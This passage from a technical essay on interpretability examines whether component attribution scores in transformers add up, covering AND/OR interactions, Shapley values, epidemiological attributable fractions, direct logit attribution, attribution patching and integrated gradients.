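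The October and June results agree well where they overlap. On the Mary and John task, Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of two name movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven changed linearly with the dose, all in the direction that counteracted it. The steepest slopes were those of L10H7 (−0.89), L11H2 (−0.13) and L10H2 (−0.08). The same three heads, in the same order, had the largest changes in removal effect in the June passage above.

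However, linear opposition cannot produce the largest interactions in the June results. In a linear network, a counterweight reduces a head's noising and denoising scores by the same amount, so INT is zero. The denoising score of the name mover L9H9 is almost nine times its noising score, which requires a nonlinear effect.

The prompts may account for this difference. Ahmad and colleagues swapped the two names, which is close to the condition where the noising and denoising rankings correlate at 0.919. L9H9's high denoising score comes from prompts with new names. The weights of GPT-2 small suggest that the name movers influence the later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend. If L10H7 opposes "Mary" by attending back to that name in the text, it can't do so when the name isn't in the prompt, and L9H9's restored output would meet little opposition. Neither study tests this explanation,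 but varying the dose on prompts with new names would.

Ahmad and colleagues also found some interactions that a single line per component doesn't capture. In models with two core neurons, slightly weakening both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. The response of L11H10, the other negative name mover, was clearly curved, but became nearly straight and almost four times as steep when they also held L10H7 at its swapped value.

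### Counts of gates and ratios of effects

Two other studies give summary figures for how components combine, but these figures depend heavily on how the researchers computed them.

Chen and colleagues classified the connections in GPT-2 small as AND, OR or ADDER on three tasks, including the Mary and John task. They searched for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising. They labeled connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. With ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output, the three types were almost equally common. EAP, a gradient-based method, found far fewer OR connections. A third method, EdgePruning, found few AND or OR connections.

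These proportions mostly reflect the search methods. Chen and colleagues aimed for noising and denoising circuits of about the same size, and two sets of equal size have the same number of members outside their overlap. This pushes the counts of AND and OR toward each other regardless of how the network computes. The ADDER label doesn't establish additivity either, because a connection can have very different scores under noising and denoising and still be included in both circuits.

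The connections behaved roughly as their labels predict. Removing two AND connections into the same component did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did clearly more. ADDER gates also contributed most to the output. In the Mary and John circuit, AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions, and OR gates combined heads with the same function. These results are better evidence about how the network is organized than the proportions are.

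Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of single cells instead of text. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few features out of thousands. Kendiukhov chose eight sets of three features, mostly related to the same biological process, and ablated them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells. The measure was the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects:

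R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

Here d is the standardized change in a feature of a later layer. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects averaged 0.59 for three features from the same process, so the separate effects summed to about 170 percent of the joint effect. The median ratio for pairs in an earlier study was 0.74. The joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94 percent of 5,000 measurements and larger in only seven.

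Kendiukhov interprets this as massive redundancy and concludes that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But under an AND reader, removing either of two heads, or both, lowers the output by 1, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the individual effects is 0.5. Under an OR reader, removing either head alone has no effect and removing both has an effect of 1, so the ratio is infinite. We would therefore expect ratios below 1 from AND gates, or from features that work in series. Each set contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, so a series is a likely explanation. The one set that mixed two biological processes had an even lower ratio, 0.56, which also counts against the features being copies of the same information.

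The formula also lowers the ratio. If one feature raises the measured activation by 2 and another lowers it by 1, and their effects add exactly, the ratio is 1/3 because the denominator sums absolute values. Standardizing also distorts the ratio because it divides each change by a measure of spread that can differ between ablations. The study shows that single-feature effects in Geneformer predict joint effects poorly, but 0.59 is not a clean measure of redundancy or synergy.

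### When adding is a fair approximation

Some components in trained networks, such as L10H10 and the three name movers, are almost exactly additive. On the year-completion task, the cross-interaction between the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 is only −0.039, although other pairs of early MLPs interact strongly.

Whole networks can also be nearly additive. The rank correlation of 0.996 suggests that noising and denoising can be nearly equivalent for a one-word change. Most of the compiled Tracr programs that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested had practically no interaction between a component and its bypass. Even in the 30 of 129 programs that did, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output. In these programs, interaction arises only when an operation combines the component's output with something else that the corrupted input changes, such as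 when it compares two counts. The Tracr programs show that a transformer can be additive, but not that additivity is common, because training does not guarantee that variables stay separate as they do in Tracr.

In 2024, Harshay Shah, Andrew Ilyas and Aleksander Madry ablated many random subsets of components in image classifiers and language models, and fitted a linear model that gives each component one fixed weight. The sums of these weights predicted fairly well how ablating new random subsets would change the output. This is evidence that additive scores can be useful even for sets of many components.

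But a linear model can predict well on average even when some components interact strongly. Suppose each run ablates a random 5 percent of components, and two of them feed an OR reader. Losing one matters only in the 5 percent of runs where the other is also gone, so the best-fitting weight for each is 0.05. The linear model then predicts that removing both will lower the reader's output by 0.1, when it actually lowers it by 1. Both are missing in only one run out of 400, so this error hardly affects the model's average accuracy. A linear model fitted to random subsets is therefore most reliable for other random subsets of about the same size, and much less reliable for a set of components chosen because they do the same job.

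Adding up scores is most reasonable when the clean and corrupted inputs differ little, the behavior score is a logit difference, and the components work in parallel on separate parts of the task. If one component feeds another, both scores count the same path, even when the inputs are similar. A researcher can check a set of components by ablating them all together and comparing the effect with the sum of their individual ablation effects. Agreement supports adding the scores for that set on those inputs, but positive and negative interactions may have canceled, so smaller groups within the set need their own check.

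## How do Shapley values make the shares add up, and what do they hide?

When components are restored one after another, their gains always sum to the total effect, unlike the effects of removing or restoring each component separately. But each component's gain depends on its place in the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging each component's gain over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way for players to divide what they win together, and epidemiologists, neuroscientists and interpretability researchers have since adopted it.

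### Computing a Shapley value

To compute Shapley values, we set all n components to baseline, restore them one at a time in some order, and record how much the behavior score rises at each step. The Shapley value of component A, written φ_A, is the average rise when A is restored, taken over all n! orders.

A's gain depends on which components come before it, but not on how we arrange them, so we can group the orders. If the components in a set S come before A, there are |S|! ways to arrange them and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the components that come after A. Therefore

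φ_A = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and A) − v(S)]

where S runs over every set of components that does not include A.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, apply this formula to three parts of a single attention head. The query (Q) and the key (K) determine which positions the head attends to, and the value (V) determines what it copies from them. Giving each part either its clean or its corrupted activation produces eight combinations. For the query, the formula becomes

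φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

The first bracket is the query's restoring effect and the last is its removal effect. On the Mary and John task, the query had the largest share in name mover heads, and the key had the largest in S-inhibition heads.

Three components take eight runs and ten take 1,024, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would take about 2 × 10^43. Researchers therefore estimate the average from a random sample of orders. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals for cohort and case-control studies*, do this for risk factors of a disease. For a network, the algorithm is:

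1. Draw a random order of the components.
2. Starting from the baseline, restore the components in that order and measure v after each step.
3. Assign each change in v to the component restored at that step.
4. Repeat for many orders and average each component's changes.

Epidemiologists remove risk factors instead of restoring components, but the average is the same, because removal in one order produces the same changes as restoration in the reverse order. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, suggest at least 1,000 orders. If a component's gain is 1 in half of all orders and 0 in the other half, averaging over 1,000 orders gives an estimate of its Shapley value with a standard error of about 0.016. Using 1,000 orders for the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small takes about 155,000 runs per input.

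### Four axioms and an accounting rule

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other scores satisfy all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set of other components get the same score.
- Null player: a component that never changes v gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if a behavior score is the sum of two others, each component's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

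Efficiency holds however the components work, because the gains in any one order sum to the total effect, and so do the gains averaged across orders. Even a single random order gives scores that sum to exactly 100 percent, although they may be far from the Shapley values. Ferguson and colleagues similarly note in the 2020 paper that the sum for risk factors is the same in every order because of how they define the fractions, not because of an assumption about the disease.

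Efficiency is therefore a rule for assigning the shares, not a finding about the network. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses a separate network to predict the Shapley value of each input token in models that process pictures and text. It then shifts the predictions so that they have the right sum, which they would have however bad they were.

The proof that only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms also shows how they treat interactions. We can write any v as v(none) plus a term m(T) for each set of components T, where m(T) is added only when every component in T works. For a single component, m is its restoring effect. For a pair, it is the interaction contrast I. For a larger set, it is the set's joint gain minus the terms for all its smaller subsets.

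Now consider one of these terms on its own. Components outside T do not affect it, so they get zero by the null player axiom. The components in T are interchangeable, so they get equal scores by symmetry, and these sum to m(T) by efficiency. Additivity then lets us combine the terms:

φ_A = Σ m(T) / |T|, over all sets T that contain A

Shapley values split each interaction equally among the components that take part in it. The equal split follows from the axioms, and no experiment on the network could confirm or refute it.

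### Dividing the joint cancers

Rothman and Greenland's cancer rates were 1 for people who neither smoke nor drink, 4 for those who only smoke, 3 for those who only drink, and 12 for those who do both. Two causes can be added in only two orders.

| Order | Added by smoking | Added by alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking first | 4 − 1 = 3 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Alcohol first | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

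Smoking gets 6 of the 11 excess cases and alcohol gets 5. As shares of all 12 cases, that is 50 percent for smoking, 42 percent for alcohol and 8 percent for the background. The attributable fractions were 75 percent for smoking and 67 percent for alcohol.

The other formula gives the same result. It splits the interaction contrast of 6 equally between the two habits, so smoking gets 3 + 3 = 6 and alcohol gets 2 + 3 = 5.

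Other divisions also sum to 11. If we divided the interaction in proportion to the separate effects, 3 to 2, smoking would get 6.6 cases and alcohol 4.4. This rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, and violates only additivity. Additivity is useful when we average behavior scores over many prompts, because it makes the average of the Shapley values equal to the Shapley value of the average. It is much less clear why additivity should determine how we divide cancers that needed both habits. In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) give an example in which the Shapley value splits an interaction equally, while integrated gradients, a method based on derivatives, splits it one third to two thirds. Both sets of scores sum to the total.

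### Different networks with the same scores

For two components, each component's Shapley value is the average of its removal effect and its restoring effect. The three readers from the first section therefore all get the same scores.

| Reader | Removal effects of A and B | Restoring effects of A and B | Shapley values of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both (AND) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
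| Either is enough (OR) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| Averages them | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

Someone who knew only the Shapley values could not tell whether removing A would eliminate all, none or half of the behavior.

When a behavior needs "(A and B) or C", averaging over orders gives A and B some credit, while patching in either direction scored both at zero. Restoring A produces the behavior only if B is already working and C is not. This happens only in the order B, A, C, which is one of six, so A's Shapley value is 1/6. B also gets 1/6. Restoring C produces the behavior unless A and B both come before it, which leaves four of the six orders, so C gets 2/3.

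The Shapley values therefore show that A and B matter. They show which components matter for any yes-or-no behavior that adding a component never stops. A component that belongs to a causal pie makes a difference when it completes that pie, so its Shapley value is positive, while a component that belongs to none never makes a difference and gets zero. But the values 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 would also fit an additive network in which removing A always lowers the score by 1/6. In the actual network, removing A lowers the score by 0 if C works, and by 1 if B works and C does not.

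A component can also get a large Shapley value when its removal effect is zero. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) illustrates this with a chain of three variables. X2 is X1 plus random noise, X3 is X2 plus random noise, and the outcome is X3 plus more noise. The game measures how well a set of variables predicts the outcome. X1 and X2 add nothing to the prediction once X3 is known, so removing either has no effect. But their Shapley values are 2/6 and 5/6 out of a total of 3, or 11 and 28 percent.

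Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average with the minimum gain over all sets, which gives X1 and X2 zero. This works if a variable that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. They extend the method to attention heads and circuits under similar conditions, but the AND reader doesn't meet them. Restoring A alone adds nothing, so A's minimum gain is zero and A looks redundant, even though removing A from the intact network eliminates the behavior.

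*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) measured all 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, replacing the output of each head outside a combination with its mean activation. The table shows how much each of five heads added to the logit difference, depending on which of the other nine were working.

| Head | With none of the other nine | Lowest gain | Highest gain |
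|---|---|---|---|
| L9H6, name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| L9H9, name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| L10H0, name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| L8H6, S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| L5H5, induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |

A head's Shapley value must lie between its lowest and highest gains. Each of the three name movers helps the right answer in some contexts and hurts it in others. The results varied little between five samples of prompts, so noise does not explain these differences. L8H6 always helps, but by almost six times as much in one context as in another. A researcher who measures all the combinations already has the lowest and highest gains, and reporting them next to the Shapley value would show this variation.

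### Average attributable fractions

Epidemiologists used this averaging before interpretability researchers did. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* drew on game theory and used three axioms to justify how it divided a risk among joint causes. In 1995, Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller introduced two measures, the sequential and the average attributable fraction. A sequential fraction is the further drop in disease from removing one risk factor after removing others. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes their example of chronic cough. Removing smoking would prevent 41.2 percent of cases, and removing both smoking and occupational dust would prevent 51.2 percent, so dust gets 10.0 percent if it is removed second. Averaging a factor's sequential fractions over all removal orders gives its average attributable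 fraction, which is a Shapley value.

Rückinger, von Kries and Toschke (2009), in *An illustration of and programs estimating attributable fractions in large scale surveys*, compared these measures in 2,217 Americans aged 40 or older, of whom 279 had cardiovascular disease. When they calculated the fraction separately for each of seven risk factors, the fractions summed to 260 percent. Confounding explains part of this, since older people, for example, more often have high blood pressure, but the fractions from one of their adjusted methods still summed to 203 percent. The next table shows the sequential fractions for two orders and the average over all 5,040 orders.

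| Risk factor | Removed in this order | Removed in reverse order | Average | Average without hypertension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 54.0% | 13.3% | 30.9% | 37.4% |
| Male sex | 10.5% | 6.6% | 9.8% | 10.2% |
| Hypertension | 11.9% | 15.3% | 15.7% | – |
| High total cholesterol | 5.5% | 12.7% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Low HDL cholesterol | 3.2% | 10.6% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
| Smoking | 3.9% | 20.8% | 11.4% | 12.0% |
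| Diabetes | 1.3% | 11.0% | 5.4% | 6.5% |
| Sum | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 86.6% |

Smoking gets 3.9 percent if it comes sixth in the order and 20.8 percent if it comes second. Rückinger and colleagues consider the average fractions the most plausible, partly because they do not sum to more than 100 percent. I don't think this is evidence for the averages, since the fractions from both of the other orders have the same sum by construction. According to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, no statistical test or other empirical method can compare the approaches.

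Risk factors can also cause one another. Ferguson and colleagues (2020) give the example of a better diet that lowers blood pressure. Most earlier calculations changed diet but kept everyone's blood pressure the same, which can bias the sequential fractions. The average fractions may be less biased, because errors in different orders partly cancel.

The same thing can happen with network components in series. In the earlier chain, where B copies A's output, the game is an AND if B recomputes its output from A's baseline output, and an OR if we paste in B's saved clean activation. Both games give A and B Shapley values of ½, so the average hides both how the network works and which experiment the researcher ran.

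### Counting one component as two

Suppose B under the AND reader is an MLP layer, and we count its two halves, B1 and B2, as separate components. The behavior needs A, B1 and B2, so each gets 1/3. A's share has dropped from 1/2 to 1/3, although the network is the same and removing A still eliminates the whole behavior. If we divided B into 99 parts and the behavior needed them all, A's share would be 1 percent.

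A's share can also rise. Under the OR reader, A and B get 1/2 each. If we split B into two halves that must both work, the behavior needs "A or (B1 and B2)". This is the earlier example with A in place of C, so A now gets 2/3.

These changes occur because the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved, and the number of components depends on how finely we divide the network. A component that does not interact with B keeps its score however we split B. A's removal effect does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how we count the components that stay intact.

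A risk factor's share can also depend heavily on which other factors are on the list. When Rückinger and colleagues left out hypertension, which had accounted for 15.7 points, the sum fell by only 3.7. The shares of the other six factors rose by a total of 12 points, including 6.5 for age. The researchers also had to refit their statistical model, so these changes don't come only from dividing the total among fewer factors. Similarly, a head's Shapley value may change if a researcher who has scored only heads starts counting MLP layers too.

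One solution is to divide the total among groups first and then within each group. Under the AND reader, A would then keep its 1/2, and B1 and B2 would get 1/4 each. Epidemiologists have methods of this kind. *Partitioning methods for multifactorial risk attribution* (Land, Vogel and Gefeller, 2001) reviews measures for exposures in hierarchical classes as well as for exposures of equal rank. However, the shares generally depend on how we choose the groups. In a transformer, for example, we could group heads by layer or by function.

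### From brain lesions to attention heads

Neuroscientists turned to Shapley values because of a problem that resembles backup heads. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) explain in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that most studies had damaged or deleted one element of a biological system at a time, often with little visible effect. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) instead computed Shapley values from experiments that disable several elements at once. They tested the method on a model of a neural system and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivate parts of the brain. Their paper cites the epidemiologists' work in *Averaging attributable fractions in the multifactorial situation* by Gefeller, Land and Eide (1998).

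Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee's SHAP (2017) made Shapley values a standard way to score the input features of a machine learning model. Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied them to the internal parts of image classifiers. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 destroyed its accuracy. This is good evidence that Shapley values can find a small set of parts that a network depends on, but not that each filter's share is meaningful, because a method can rank parts well without measuring their contributions accurately.

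### Which game?

In an influential 2020 objection to SHAP and similar methods, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi pointed out that Shapley's theorem guarantees unique scores only for a fixed v, and researchers define v for a model in many ways. Different definitions give different scores, so the theorem cannot show that any one set of scores is right. Some definitions even give credit to features that the model does not use.

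Three papers from 2026 show how different the games for attention heads can be:

- Saurez and colleagues use how well a head's output aligns with a direction that separates the two answers.
- *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses the entropy (unpredictability) of the positions that heads attend to most.
- *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) treats measurements of heads as inputs to a separate classifier, which predicts whether the language model's answer is correct.

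None of these games measures what happens to the model's behavior when a head stops working. A head could help the classifier predict errors without causing any of them. The second paper uses its scores to choose which heads to prune, but a head with predictable attention may still be essential to the output.

That paper also keeps only the terms for single heads and pairs in the formula for φ_A, which can break efficiency. For a behavior that needs any two of three heads, the terms are 0 for each head, 1 for each pair and −2 for all three. The shortened formula gives each head a score of 1, so the scores sum to 300 percent of the behavior. The true Shapley values are 1/3 each.

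Aghilar and colleagues accept that the baseline defines what they measure and do not claim that theirs is the only correct one. This is a reasonable answer to Sundararajan and Najmi. Someone who wants to compare a head's activation with its average can use the average as the baseline and report that choice. But the axioms do not justify the choice, so the researcher has to justify it separately.

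### Networks that never occur

I. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that Shapley values have problems however we fill in the missing features. If we draw them independently of the features we keep, we get unrealistic inputs, on which the model may behave strangely. If we draw only realistic values, a feature the model ignores can get credit because it correlates with one the model uses.

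The first problem is that ablating components creates artificial states, which dominate the Shapley average. A head is equally likely to come at any position in the order. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effect of removing a head from the intact network therefore has a weight of 1/144, and so does the effect of restoring it when all the other heads are ablated. The remaining 142/144 of the weight, or almost 99 percent, comes from networks in which some of the other heads work and some do not.

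Dominik Janzing, Lenon Minorics and Patrick Blöbaum defended independent draws in 2020. They argued that explaining a model is a causal problem, so we should ask what it would output if we set its inputs to certain values, even unrealistic ones. I find this a convincing defense of the individual measurements, since the network does produce those outputs, but a less convincing defense of the average. A researcher who wants to know what a head does in normal use has little reason to give nearly all the weight to heavily damaged networks.

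Kumar and colleagues also objected to summarizing an interacting system with one number per feature. In 2021 they proposed Shapley residuals, which measure how far a game is from being additive, and therefore how much information the Shapley values leave out.

### Relevant parts with a score of zero

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva found classifiers for which exact SHAP scores misrank the features. They call a feature relevant if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. Such a set is a kind of causal pie. In their examples, some irrelevant features get nonzero scores and some relevant ones get zero.

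A model with two inputs can show the first error. Suppose it outputs 1 if x1 is 1 or x2 is 0, and both inputs are 1. Then x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. Let v be the average output when we keep some inputs fixed and replace the rest with coin flips. Then v is 3/4 with neither input fixed, 1 with only x1 fixed, 1/2 with only x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are 3/8 for x1 and −1/8 for x2, so the irrelevant input gets a nonzero share.

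The score for x2 correctly reflects that, if we do not know x1, learning that x2 is 1 makes an output of 1 less likely. The score is misleading only if we read it as a measure of relevance. The same could happen in a network if we replaced activations with those from other inputs chosen at random.

For the second error, suppose the behavior score is the sum of two parts. One is 1 if C works, and the other is 1 if exactly one of A and B works. Restoring A adds 1 if B is at baseline and subtracts 1 if B works, so A's average gain is zero, and so is B's. C gets the total effect of 1. A changes the score in every context but gets the same Shapley value as a component that does nothing. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but each of the three name movers in Aghilar and colleagues' results may have effects that partly cancel, since each helps in some contexts and hurts in others.

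Huang, Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé later showed that a different choice of v avoids the known errors, so the fault lies partly in SHAP's choice of v rather than in the Shapley value itself. For a network, we could set v(S) to 1 if the components in S guarantee the behavior whatever the others do, and to 0 otherwise. Adding a component could then never turn a 1 into a 0, so a component would have a positive score if and only if it belonged to a pie. But each component would still get ½ under both AND and OR.

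## Which other attribution scores add up by construction?

Several scores that take less compute than Shapley values also add up exactly. Researchers get the exact sum by either freezing part of the network or choosing a path between two inputs. However, these scores do not measure the effects of removing components. If scores add up while part of the network is frozen, that does not show that removal effects will add up once that part can change.

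### Direct logit attribution

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logits are nearly a linear function of its final state. Direct logit attribution uses this to convert each component's output into logits separately. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional prediction from the stream at an earlier layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the logit difference between two answers y and y′ as

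logit(y) − logit(y′) = (w·e + Σ w·a_i + Σ w·m_l) / ρ

Here e is the token embedding, a_i is the output of head i, and m_l is the output of the MLP in layer l, all at the position where the model predicts the answer. The direction w comes from the model's weights and separates the two answers. The model divides by ρ, the root mean square of the stream's entries. A component's score is its term divided by ρ, and the scores of all components and the embedding sum exactly to the logit difference.

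The direct scores add up because they all use the same divisor, ρ, taken from the intact run. But removing a component also changes the divisor, as in self-repair. Suppose the stream has two numbers, the model divides both by the stream's length, and the first result is the logit. If components A and B each write (3, 4), the stream is (6, 8), its length is 10, and the logit is 0.6. Each component gets a direct score of 0.3. Removing either one leaves (3, 4), with length 5, so the logit is still 0.6.

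*READ* (2026), which studies attribution in video models, makes the same point about any contribution that only rescales the stream. In its model, 32 to 44 percent of the readout direction lay along the stream and so had no effect on the logit. *READ* instead scores each layer by the change in the normalized logit when that layer adds to the stream. These scores also sum exactly, for the same reason that the gains in a single order of restoration do.

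Later components can also respond to a removal. Suppose head A contributes 4 to a logit difference of 8, and a later head B contributes 1. B is a backup that contributes 4 when A is missing.

| Direct contribution | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Logit difference | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

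Every column adds up exactly. In the intact run, the direct scores of A and B sum to 5, which is also the drop in logit difference from removing both heads. But removing either head alone lowers the logit difference by only 1, so the separate removal effects sum to 2, or 40 percent of the joint effect. A has four times B's direct score and the same removal effect. The equation holds in every run, but we can't use it to predict which entries will change from one run to the next.

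Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, patched neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt where the model names the country that Barcelona is in. For two neurons, the direct effect of patching was 5.35 and 12.2 times the full effect. These were extreme cases, as the median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect.

Direct scores can also miss components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* notes that they credit the last component that wrote toward the answer, not the source of its information. A component that works at an earlier position in the text has no direct effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) adds that a head's direct score can have the wrong sign if a later head cancels its output.

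A component can have a small direct score because large contributions within it mostly cancel. In an example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), a model's final layer has a direct score of only +0.7 logits. Features for verification and checking add 3.5 logits at that layer, but other features offset most of this.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching includes the responses of later components, but it needs a separate run for each component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients. The estimated removal effect is

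(clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the behavior score

The gradient is the slope of the behavior score at the clean input, and the method assumes this slope stays the same as the activation changes. The estimates for parallel components therefore sum to the estimated effect of patching them all together, because a linear function's response to several changes is the sum of its responses to each. This estimated effect can differ from the real one. In the earlier example with a score of x²/4, the slope is 1 when both heads are clean, so each head gets an estimate of 1. The estimates sum to 2, but patching both heads lowers the score by only 1.

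When components are in series, the gradient at the earlier one includes the path through the later one, so attribution patching counts that path twice, as real patching does.

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways attribution patching can miss an important component, one of which is saturation. Attention weights come from the softmax function, which is nearly flat when one position already gets almost all the attention. Suppose a corrupted key lowers a position's attention score, relative to the other positions, from 6 to −2. Its attention weight then falls from 0.998 to 0.12, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a drop of only 0.02. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights with the corrupted query or key and use gradients only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra runs.

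The other problem is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a neuron's direct effect is 12.2 times its full effect, its indirect effect must cancel most of the direct one, and an error of less than 10 percent in the indirect part could reduce the estimate to zero. GradDrop corrects for this by repeating the calculation once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and averaging the absolute values of the results. It greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that attribution patching had missed. One of them had no direct effect, so cancellation with a direct effect cannot explain why attribution patching missed it.

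The scores from the combined method, AtP\*, no longer add up to any particular effect, because they are averages of absolute values. This is reasonable because the method is meant to choose components for real patching afterward. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well it ranks components, not whether the estimated sizes are right.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors of ordinary attribution patching are across fourteen combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. Some of this error may arise because they scored behavior by the log probability of the right token, which is less linear than a logit difference.

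A second-order correction reduces the error by adding ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the Hessian of the behavior score. On the Mary and John task in Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the error from 19.8 to 8.4 percent, and splitting the change into five steps lowered it to 3.5 percent. On factual recall in the same model, five steps only lowered the error from 53.2 to 48.7 percent. In GPT-2, head L4H11 ranked 7th by real patching on the Mary and John task but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

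More accurate scores do not necessarily sum to something closer to the whole behavior. When several components change together, the second-order effect also includes a term δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j for each pair of components. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because they do not affect the ranking of single components, but they are the second-order part of the interactions that keep removal effects from summing to the whole.

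The product f = ab is the clearest example. Let a and b both be 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean input. The function is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed, so attribution patching makes no error. It gives the true removal effects at the clean input, which sum to 200 percent of the whole behavior, and the true restoring effects at the corrupted input, which sum to 0 percent. These are the same totals as under the AND reader.

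### Integrated gradients and conductance

Integrated gradients avoids both results by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced it for the inputs of a network. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together along a straight line. At each point on the line, the chain rule splits the change in f into one part per input. Over the whole line, these parts sum to f(x) − f(x′), the total effect. The method holds no input fixed, but its scores depend on the path.

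For the product ab, a and b both equal α along the straight line. The slope with respect to a is b, so the score of a is the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is ½. By symmetry, the score of b is the same. If b instead equals a² along the path, the scores are ⅓ for a and ⅔ for b. If a goes from 0 to 1 before b changes, the scores are 0 for a and 1 for b. The scores sum to 1 on all of these paths, while the removal effects of a and b are both 1 regardless of the path.

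Completeness therefore does not determine which path to use. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that further axioms can single out the straight line. But the straight line gives each head ½ under the AND, OR and averaging readers, as Shapley values do.

The same integral can give real patching effects if only one component is moved directly and the others stay at their clean values except where they recompute in response. Zhang and Wang use it this way for single heads. With enough steps, each head's score approaches its patching effect. Each head then has its own path, ending at a different run, so the scores no longer divide one change along a shared path and don't have to sum to it.

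Conductance, which Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2018, extends integrated gradients to hidden units. If h_j is the activation of unit j, its score is

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) (dh_j/dα) dα

The hidden activations usually don't move in a straight line, even though the input still does. Suppose the output is the product of two hidden units, one rising as α and the other as α². The first unit gets a score of ⅓ and the second gets ⅔, although the product is symmetric in them and removing either one eliminates the output.

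*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a method called CODEC. Applied to ResNet-50, an image classifier, CODEC scores each hidden unit's contribution to the logit of the top class. The contributions within a layer sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Multiplying each activation by its final gradient takes less compute but does not guarantee this.

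Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps, so the units' contributions add up only approximately. In the product example, this approximation gives each variable 0.55, for a sum of 110 percent. CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder to group the contributions into recurring patterns called modes. This stage keeps only positive contributions and reconstructs them imperfectly, so the exact sum does not carry over to the modes.

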